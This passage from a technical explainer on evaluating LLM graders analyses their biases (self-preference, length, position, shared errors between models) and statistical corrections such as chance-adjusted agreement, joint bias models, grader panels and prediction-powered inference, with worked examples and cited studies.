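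*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) divides self-preference into giving undeserved credit to the grader's own worse answers and failing to recognise the merit of its better ones. These errors run in opposite directions and can cancel out, like the wrong passes and wrong fails in the audit, so a grader with no net self-preference may still pass many of its own bad answers.

### Errors shared with the graded model

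Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a raw agreement rate says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

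Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products, then averages over questions. If only the final answers are available, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which they match. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $k$ options per question, it is

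$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}.$$

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike some earlier measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and give the same answer 85% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is 0.197/0.347, or about 0.57. Two models that are each right half the time would have the same CAPA if they gave the same answer only 71% of the time.

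Goel and colleagues tested whether graders favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Every grader tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher scores were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate graders. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine graders.

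A grader's leniency toward related models can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it used one model's answers to mark others. The grading model overrated less accurate models, especially its relatives, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared, and it underrated more accurate models.

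Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong supervision, training three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teachers of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to the teacher. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and it fell to −0.35 but remained significant after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student. A plausible explanation is that a teacher with different strengths can pass on knowledge that the student lacks. On questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42% of the time.

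Both findings are correlations. To show that similarity causes the effect, researchers would need to make a model less similar without changing its ability, and Goel and colleagues say this is still an open problem. They also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, using a grader from another company will offer less protection against shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that graders from different providers are about as correlated as those from the same one, which weakens the case for panels of graders.

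Graders can disagree with the reference evaluator in the same places for reasons other than shared error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of grader with human raters and found that both disagreed with the raters in the same places. Both may have learned the same habits from their training data, but the human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the marking scheme, or disagreed among themselves. The data couldn't distinguish between these explanations. An auditor should check the reference evaluator's labels before treating such cases as grader errors.

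### Estimating several biases together

Leaderboards often rank models from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model an ability $\theta$ and derives its chance of winning from the difference in abilities. Katoch and colleagues add terms for the grader's biases:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + \lambda_{A,r} - \lambda_{B,r}).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\gamma$ is the advantage of the first position, and $\lambda_{A,r}$ is grader $r$'s affinity for model A. In practice they also include the length of the answers and each grader's own position habit. For scores on a scale, their model compares each score $k$ with the score just below it. When grader $r$ marks model $n$'s answer to prompt $p$, the odds of the higher score satisfy

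$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_p - \alpha_r - \tau_k,$$

where $\delta_p$ is the difficulty of the prompt, $\alpha_r$ the severity of the grader and $\tau_k$ the threshold for reaching score $k$. The two kinds of data share the same abilities, so one can fit them together by maximising $L_{\text{pairs}}^{\omega} \times L_{\text{scores}}^{1-\omega}$, the product of their likelihoods. Katoch and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 0.5.

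Katoch and colleagues fitted their statistical model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The length coefficient was +0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. Between two equally able models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of the time. The position coefficient was −0.165, which favours the second answer. They present this effect as confirmed, but its interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero.

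The affinity for models from GPT-4's provider was larger, at +0.411, enough for such a model to win 60% of comparisons against an equally good one. This estimate has no interval and needs more caution. If a single grader supplies all the verdicts, $\theta_A$ and $\lambda_{A,r}$ always appear as a sum, so the data can't separate a good model from a favoured one. The paper's plot also shows models from GPT-4's provider moving up after the correction, although removing favouritism should move them down.

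The joint model is most useful when the comparisons are unbalanced. In the MT-Bench data, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b the reverse, so any position bias would help one model and hurt the other. The corrected ranking and the ordinary one had a rank correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. In simulations with 30 models and six ways of scheduling comparisons, the joint model usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than win rates or average scores did. Its advantage was largest with uneven schedules, where the simpler methods stopped improving before they reached the right order. These simulations only test the method on graders that behave as its equations assume, which real graders may not do.

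### Searching for unknown biases

All of these methods require someone to name the feature first. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for new ones. BiasScope starts with a list of seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Each round has five steps:

1. A strong model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exhibit a bias from the list, while keeping it wrong.
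2. The grader under test chooses between the answers and explains its choice.
3. Where it chose wrongly, it explains its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
4. The strong model reads the explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
5. The strong model applies each new candidate to a separate test set, JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. If the grader's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list.

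BiasScope found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models within four rounds. They included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. On average, the edits raised the error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points on maths.

The search found fewer biases in larger Qwen2.5 models: 48 in the 1.5B version, 27 in the 7B and 19 in the 14B. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models are less affected, but the error rates don't clearly support this. The edits raised the 14B model's error rate by 10.1 points and the 1.5B model's by only 4.5. The 1.5B model was already wrong 48.6% of the time, close to chance, so it had little room to get worse.

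The number of biases found also depends on the search. With four times as much data, a single round found 27 biases in Mistral-7B instead of 12. The test for a valid bias is lenient because any rise in the error rate is enough, so an edit with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. The lists are better read as possible biases to test with controlled edits than as counts of real ones.

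Length may also explain much of the effect. On another test set, the edits raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They take the remaining three-point increase as evidence that length is not the whole explanation. That seems right, but the cuts also removed some of the added material, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop was due to length.

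Biases found in a small model can still affect larger ones. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder test of 1,178 answer pairs, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 20.4%. They kept only pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged whichever answer came first, so these rates show that graders can make such errors, but ordinary error rates would be much lower. *RewardExplainer* (2026) ran a similar search on a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and found six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers.

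### Bias directions inside the grader

If the grader's weights are available, researchers can look for the bias in its internal computation. A language model processes text in layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues recorded the activations for original and edited answers in three open models. For edits that had shifted the score by at least two points, they calculated the typical difference in activations between the two versions. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and each kind of bias had a different direction.

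Xu and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects the score. Adding it to the activations for an unedited answer produced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an edited answer brought the score back near its original level. A random direction of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had less than half the effect of the matching direction, but more than a random one, so the biases seem to share some of their mechanism. They claim only that the direction is sufficient to shift scores, since the grader may also produce biased scores in other ways.

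The same directions can flag risky verdicts without a strong label. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict when an unfavourable edit would lower the score by at least one point. On three benchmarks unseen in training, its AUC was 0.82. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random case with such a drop above a random case without one, so 0.5 is guessing. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63, but the comparison somewhat favours the classifier because the language model had no training on such cases. The method covers only biases that someone has already produced with edits, and it doesn't work on a grader available only through a supplier's interface.

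### What happens when a prompt targets the biases

The obvious response to a known bias is to change the prompt. Soumik compared nine strategies, including swapping the order of the answers, asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving the grader a marking scheme. The combined strategy prompts the grader for reasoning and scores on five criteria, then repeats the call with the order swapped and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table shows the combined strategy's effect on agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, and on length bias in the 50 controlled pairs.

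| Grader | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

Agreement improved clearly for Claude and Gemini Flash, and probably for Llama. But in four of the five graders, the length score shifted towards favouring longer answers, including the two that had shown no clear length bias before. Each shift is uncertain with only 50 pairs, but together they are a reason to measure every known bias again after changing a prompt. Asking only for reasoning reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, while the combined strategy left it at 0.73.

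The best strategy also depended on the data. On LLMBar, a set of pairs where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, swapping the order of the answers reduced GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. The swap turns inconsistent verdicts into ties, which are always wrong on such a test, though they may not be wrong in ordinary use, where two answers can be equally good. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

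Swapping the order of the answers has less bias to correct if the grader has no overall preference for a position. In Soumik's test with identical answers, none of the five graders favoured either position by more than 0.04. A grader with no overall preference can still change its verdicts when the order changes, as the Qwen and MiniMax graders mentioned earlier did, if the changes in each direction roughly balance.

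### Biases that are not on the list

A team could test for and correct position, length, formatting and self-preference biases and still have most of its judge's bias left. In the running example, removing the length preference leaves +4.7 of the original +5.5 points. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that correcting known biases is necessary but not sufficient. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a method that formally guarantees a limit on the harm from any measurable bias, and tests it on formatting and on the layout of the grading scheme. The guarantee can't cover a bias that the measurement misses.

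Strong labels can show that the company's list of features is incomplete, even when nobody knows which feature is missing. After making its corrections, the company can draw a fresh audit sample and recompute the judge bias for each graded model. With 500 new labels, a remaining bias of +4.7 points would have a 95% interval from about +1.7 to +7.7, so the company would know that its list was incomplete. Reading the new disagreements may suggest further features to test. Even if the remaining bias is close to zero for one model, the next may have more of a feature the list omits.

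## Testing whether more compute or data removes the error

Weak verdicts are cheap, so the obvious response to a grader's errors is to buy more verdicts. The company can test whether this helps on the 500 cases it has already audited, by counting how many wrong verdicts become right and how many right ones become wrong. If 30 become right and 10 become wrong, the error rate falls by four percentage points. The standard error of that drop is √40/500, or about 1.3 points. It would be about two points if the company had drawn a separate sample for each version. The company should also recompute the judge bias, because it can grow while the number of mistakes falls.

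Grading more cases doesn't need a test, since it only narrows the interval around the same biased score.

### Repeated calls

Calling the grader several times on each case and taking the majority verdict removes mistakes that vary from call to call. Suppose the grader errs on 10% of its calls for 80% of the cases, and on 70% of its calls for the rest. A single call is wrong 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 22%, of the time. If calls are independent and the grader errs on a case with probability $e$, the majority of five is wrong with probability

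$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}e^{j}(1-e)^{5-j}.$$

| Calls per case | Error on the easier 80% | Error on the harder 20% | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 84% | 17% |
| 25 | almost 0 | 98% | just under 20% |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 20% |

Voting assigns each case the verdict that the grader gives more often. The error is lowest at five calls and rises with more calls towards 20%, the share of cases that the grader usually gets wrong.

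Majority voting can increase the judge bias even with five calls. Suppose 70% of the answers are good and the harder cases are all bad answers. With one call, the grader wrongly passes 15% of all answers and wrongly fails 7%, a judge bias of +8 points. With five calls, it wrongly passes 16.8% and wrongly fails 0.6%, a bias of +16. Voting removes most of the wrong fails, which had been cancelling about half of the wrong passes. If the company averages the verdicts instead, counting an answer that passes three calls out of five as 0.6, the bias stays at +8 however many calls it makes.

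Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured the effect of repeated scoring on real tasks. Two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote 128 answers per problem to a set of maths, coding and puzzle problems, then scored their own answers in up to 20 rounds. For every pair of a right and a wrong answer, the researchers estimated the probability $p$ that the wrong one would score at least as high. They split $p$ into $p^2$, which they call squared bias, and $p(1-p)$, the variance. A pair that the model always misranks adds only to squared bias, while a pair it ranks at random adds 0.25 to both terms. Their "bias" therefore differs from judge bias and includes some noise at first, which is one reason it falls in the early rounds.

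Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. At 20 rounds, the squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that its share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds, but this is nearly true by definition, since averaged scores eventually settle. The accuracy of the chosen answers is more informative. On average, it levelled off 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 answers was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model, levelled off about nine points short when it chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

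A grader may give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be unreliable in other ways. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures this consistency on JudgeBench, using a scale where 1 is perfect, and reports 0.98 for both Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But swapping the order of the two answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and only 2.0% of Gemini's. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that a preference for the first position can still skew the majority verdict when the results of repeated calls are combined. Repeated calls reduce that error only if the company swaps the order for half of them.

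Repeating the grading a few times is still often worthwhile. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs matched human judgments more often than a single run did on average. Turning off random sampling in two of the models made their verdicts repeatable but less accurate. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. That paper studied solving problems rather than grading answers, but its result fits the arithmetic for questions that a model usually gets wrong. The company can compare one, three and five calls on its audit sample and stop adding calls when the error stops falling.

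### Longer reasoning

A grader that reasons before giving its verdict may find a mistake it would otherwise miss on nearly every call. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with several other uses of compute, testing small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in three of the benchmark's categories. The last column gives its compute on the Reasoning category, relative to the plain prompt.

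| Method | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Safety | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 1.00 |
| Repeated calls, combined | 77.8% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 3.00 |
| Seven worked examples | 79.2% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 8.74 |
| Marking scheme | 78.5% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 1.26 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 1.55 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 2.45 |

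Tripling the compute through repeated calls gained less than two points in any category. Having the grader reason used less compute and cut the error in the Reasoning category from 23% to 4%. Most of those errors remained after repetition, so they were systematic, but the model was able to avoid them. A company that tried only repeated calls would have wrongly concluded that its grader had reached its limit.

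The gain from reasoning depends on the task and the model. On Safety, a marking scheme did better than reasoning and used less compute. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on Chat Hard and Safety, with or without reasoning.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, but helped only a little or did harm in safety and knowledge. After reading individual cases, they concluded that reasoning helps when the grader has steps to verify and hurts when it leads the grader to weigh irrelevant considerations. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested graders of text and images, found that smaller models gained more from reasoning than those of about 30 billion parameters, and warns that extra reasoning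 may amplify a larger model's biases. A team should therefore test reasoning separately on each kind of question it grades.

### Panels of graders

Using several different models instead of one grader should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose $k$ graders have errors of equal variance $s^2$, and any two graders' errors correlate at $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right],$$

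which is what one would get from

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent graders. Nine graders with $r = 0.4$ are worth 9/4.2, or about 2.1, and five are already worth 1.9. No number of such graders can be worth more than $1/r$, which is 2.5.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance. These rates are not values of $r$, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

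More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was 13.5 points higher when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about two points. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added 6.6 points and having the same base architecture added 7.6, while higher accuracy added five. Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark the same correct answer wrong for all of them. Choosing graders from different companies reduces their shared errors a little, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

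Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $r$ for nine graders from seven model families. The graders judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Their errors correlated at 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single grader on 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

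Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 graders. On two other sets of sentences, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although Kohli needed the human labels to identify it. Rewording the prompt or changing the sampling temperature barely altered the correlation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the graders by their estimated accuracy didn't help much.

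One panel can be equivalent to more independent graders than another and still be less accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Error correlation $r$ | Worth in independent graders | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
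| Six leading models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made few mistakes but shared most of them. Adding graders that made different mistakes raised the effective number of graders, $k_{\text{eff}}$, but several of the new graders were much less accurate. The company should therefore judge a panel by its error on the audit sample and use $k_{\text{eff}}$ to decide how far to trust agreement among its graders.

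In the same paper, ten votes per case, with errors correlated at 0.21, were worth 3.5 independent ones, so counting every vote as a separate observation overstates the sample size. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category and tested whether the preferred answers won significantly more often. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. The unit of analysis should therefore be the case, however many graders vote on it.

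The formula for $k_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't account for bias that all the graders share. If each grader passes 30% of the bad answers, the average verdict is just as lenient, even when $r$ is zero. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a shared bias towards positive verdicts and concluded that majority voting was not enough to correct it. They instead let a minority of graders veto an answer. This reduces wrong passes but can increase wrong fails, so a team needs strong labels to choose how many graders a veto requires.

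### More training labels

A company can also train a small model to grade, using the weak grader's verdicts as labels. Whether a larger training set removes the mistakes in those verdicts depends on how the mistakes are distributed.

Suppose first that the weak grader mislabels 20% of cases at random, regardless of the kind of case. Among 100 similar answers that should fail, about 80 get the right label. The right label is in the majority for every kind of case, and a larger training set makes that majority easier to detect. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of case can end up with almost no error, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong.

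Now suppose that the weak grader passes 70% of wrong answers that are long and confident. A larger training set only gives stronger evidence that such answers usually pass, and the trained model learns to pass them. If $e(x)$ is the probability that the label for case $x$ is wrong, a model that learns the most common label ends with an error rate of

$$P\big(e(x)>\tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

the share of cases whose labels are usually wrong. For uniform noise below 50%, this is zero. For the grader in the voting example, it is 20%, the same limit that repeated calls reach.

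Shared wrong answers are errors of this second kind. When one model's answers serve as the answer key for another, the wrong labels are concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong option, and new questions include such options at about the same rate. A capable student can sometimes do better than the limit because it has already learned information that contradicts the wrong labels.

To find out whether the labels are the problem, the company can train one copy of the model on weak labels and another on an equal number of strong labels. If both copies make about the same number of mistakes, the cause is more likely the model or the size of the training set. If the copy trained on strong labels does clearly better, the weak labels are causing some of the other copy's mistakes.

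### Estimating the error floor

A team can estimate how far more labels would take it by training on several set sizes and fitting

$$\text{error}(N)=\text{floor}+\frac{a}{N^{c}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training labels, and $a$ and $c$ describe the part of the error that more labels can remove. Suppose the error is 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.13 at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 labels. It falls by four points, then two, then one. If each further doubling halves the drop again, the drops still to come add up to one more point, so the floor is 0.12. With $N$ in thousands, $a$ is 0.08 and $c$ is 1.

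Four points are very little evidence for a curve with three unknowns. The next table compares this fit with two others, one of which has no floor.

| Training labels | Measured error | Floor 0.12, $c$ = 1 | Floor 0.087, $c$ = 0.5 | No floor, $c$ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.192 |
| 2,000 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| 4,000 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
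| 8,000 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| 64,000 | not measured | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.082 |

If the team measured each error on 1,000 test cases with strong labels, each measurement has a standard error of about one point. All three curves stay within a point of every measurement, so the team can't tell from these data whether the error has a floor of 0.12 or no floor. With 10,000 test cases, the team could probably rule out the third curve but not the second. Training one more model on 64,000 weak labels would probably be cheaper and would test the curves where their predictions differ most. The team should use the same test cases for every training size and repeat the training a few times, since the result also varies from run to run.

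The floor can remain uncertain even when the curve fits closely. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a similar curve, $a + b/\sqrt{M}$, to the variance of their rankings after $M$ rounds. It explained over 99% of the variation, but $a$, its value for unlimited rounds, is still extrapolated from 20 rounds.

The fitted curve can also have the wrong shape. In the voting example, the error is 22% with one call, 17.9% with three and 17.4% with five. A curve fitted to those three figures would level off at about 17%, but further calls raise the error to 20%.

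### A larger grader

A larger model may correctly judge cases that the current grader usually gets wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues also had other models score the same Qwen3.5-4B answers for 20 rounds. Replacing Qwen's own scores with those of GPT-OSS-20B cut the share of misranked pairs from 17% to 7% on maths and from 23% to 13% on coding. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on maths and from 57.0% to 71.6% on coding. After 20 rounds, further scoring by Qwen would have gained very little.

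Part of the gain may come from having a different model grade the answers than the one that wrote them, but changing the model isn't enough by itself. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same squared bias as Qwen on the coding problems. The two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right on roughly half of those. Replacing one with the other would have changed which pairs were misgraded without greatly reducing the number of errors.

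Graders from the same supplier can also differ widely in how sensitive they are to answer order. In the JudgeBench figures from *Reliability without Validity*, swapping the answers changed 16.4% of the verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.2% of those from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. But a larger grader won't necessarily improve on every bias, as BiasScope's mixed results showed, and the CAPA measurements suggest that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A team can test a larger grader on the audit sample, which takes 500 calls, before paying for 10,000.

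### New information instead of repetition

A grader that lacks information may need reference material rather than more calls. Zhou and colleagues proposed giving graders such material and tested the idea on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images with reference answers written by experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered each question, and about five people rated each pair of answers. The graders compared each pair eight times, alternating the order of the two answers. The table gives the rank correlation between the graders' scores and the average human rating, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

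| Extra material | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Rating guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

With eight calls and no extra material, both graders' correlation with the human raters stayed below 0.3. Adding a reference answer raised the correlation by more than 0.2, and the cheaper Flash with a reference did far better than Pro without one. The comparison somewhat favors graders given reference answers, because the human raters had seen those answers too. Some of the gain may therefore come from the graders applying the same standard as the raters, which is still useful if that standard is right.

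Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on Olympiad-level maths, using 136 pairs of solutions that experts had compared. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given reference solutions, its correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71. Two lightweight graders with the reference solutions, Gemini Flash and Gemma 2 27B, beat every grader without them. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, so much of the benefit was available without a language model. The sample is small and all of these graders date from 2024, but every grader tested improved with the reference solutions.

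On RewardBench, the extra material was rating guidelines instead of solutions. They raised Flash's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.0% and Pro's from 88.1% to 94.4%. This result needs more caution because part of the improvement may reflect knowledge of how this benchmark rates answers. A model wrote the guidelines for the chat and safety questions after reading 20 rated answers from each group of questions, and the researchers wrote the others by hand with the benchmark's difficult categories in mind.

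Extra material didn't correct every bias equally. Among Gemini Pro's mistakes on Vibe-Eval, the share matching a preference for longer answers fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share matching a preference for formatting fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share matching a preference for its own answers stayed about the same, at 43.3% before and 45.5% after. But the total number of mistakes probably fell, so the number matching a preference for its own answers may have fallen too.

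Other answers to the same question can also supply the missing information. Buvanesh and colleagues describe a maths problem asking for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The right answer is 1/576, but many solutions assumed all three numbers were greater than 1 and arrived at 576. GPT-OSS-20B graded one of these wrong solutions by itself 20 times and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of them. When it graded the same solution in random groups of four, the solution's average score fell to 2.6. In one of these groups, another solution gave 1/576, and the contrast led the grader to check the assumption. This is a single example. Larger groups also aren't always better, since groups of eight increased the squared bias on coding problems.

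References don't help a grader that is too weak to use them. In the experiments by Jayarao and colleagues, a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in all the hard categories, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 64.0% to 57.1%. A wrong reference would also create a systematic error, since the grader would fail correct answers to that question every time. The company should therefore have its specialists check the references, starting with the questions where the grader is wrong most often. If the company plans to test many models, this is a good use of their time, because a reference solution can help grade every later model's answer to the same question, while a strong label covers only one answer.

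## Correcting scores with a small set of strong labels

Better prompts, reference answers and larger graders rarely remove all of a weak grader's error. The company can use the 500 strong labels from its audit to correct the scores for the remaining error, without knowing which biases caused it.

### Adding back the average difference

The simplest correction takes the average weak label over all 10,000 answers and adds the average difference between the strong and weak labels on the audit sample. With $N$ weak labels and $n$ audited answers, the corrected score is

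$$\hat b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-w_j).$$

Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023. Chaganty and colleagues applied an essentially equivalent one to ROUGE and similar formulas in 2018.

Suppose the specialists pass 356 of the 500 audited answers. The weak grader passes 385 of the same 500, wrongly passing 45 and wrongly failing 16. The specialists' average is 0.712 and the weak grader's is 0.770, a difference of −0.058. The corrected score is therefore 0.755 − 0.058, or 0.697, close to the true 0.70.

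The corrected score is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions with fresh samples would equal the true score. The audited answers are a random sample of the answers being graded, so the average weak label has the same expected value in both sets. The two weak averages therefore cancel in expectation, leaving only the expected strong label. This works however bad the grader is, as long as the audit sample is random and the grader, prompt and settings stay the same throughout.

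A bad grader makes the corrected score less precise instead. Dorner and colleagues give its variance as

$$\frac{\text{Var}(w)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(s-w)}{n}.$$

For model A, with $b$ = 0.70, $p$ = 0.95 and $q$ = 0.70, the variance of a weak label is 0.755 × 0.245, or 0.185. The difference $s-w$ is −1 for the 9% of answers that wrongly pass, +1 for the 3.5% that wrongly fail and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.125 − 0.055², or 0.122. With 10,000 weak labels and 500 strong ones, the total is 0.000262. The standard error is 0.0162 and the 95% margin 0.032, compared with 0.040 for the 500 strong labels alone. About 93% of the variance comes from the audit sample, so even a million weak labels would only narrow the margin to 0.031. (The formula treats the audited answers as separate from the 10,000, but counting them among the 10,000 makes almost no difference.)

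### Giving the weak labels less weight

The correction can also be written as an adjustment to the strong average:

$$\hat b_\lambda=\bar s_{\text{audit}}+\lambda\,(\bar w_{\text{all}}-\bar w_{\text{audit}}).$$

With $\lambda$ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with $\lambda$ = 0 it ignores the weak grader. In the example, the grader passed 77.0% of the audited answers but only 75.5% of all answers, so the audited answers were probably slightly better than the rest by chance. The strong average of 0.712 should therefore be lowered slightly, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$.

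The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. The weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(w)},$$

and the variance is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}\left[1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right],$$

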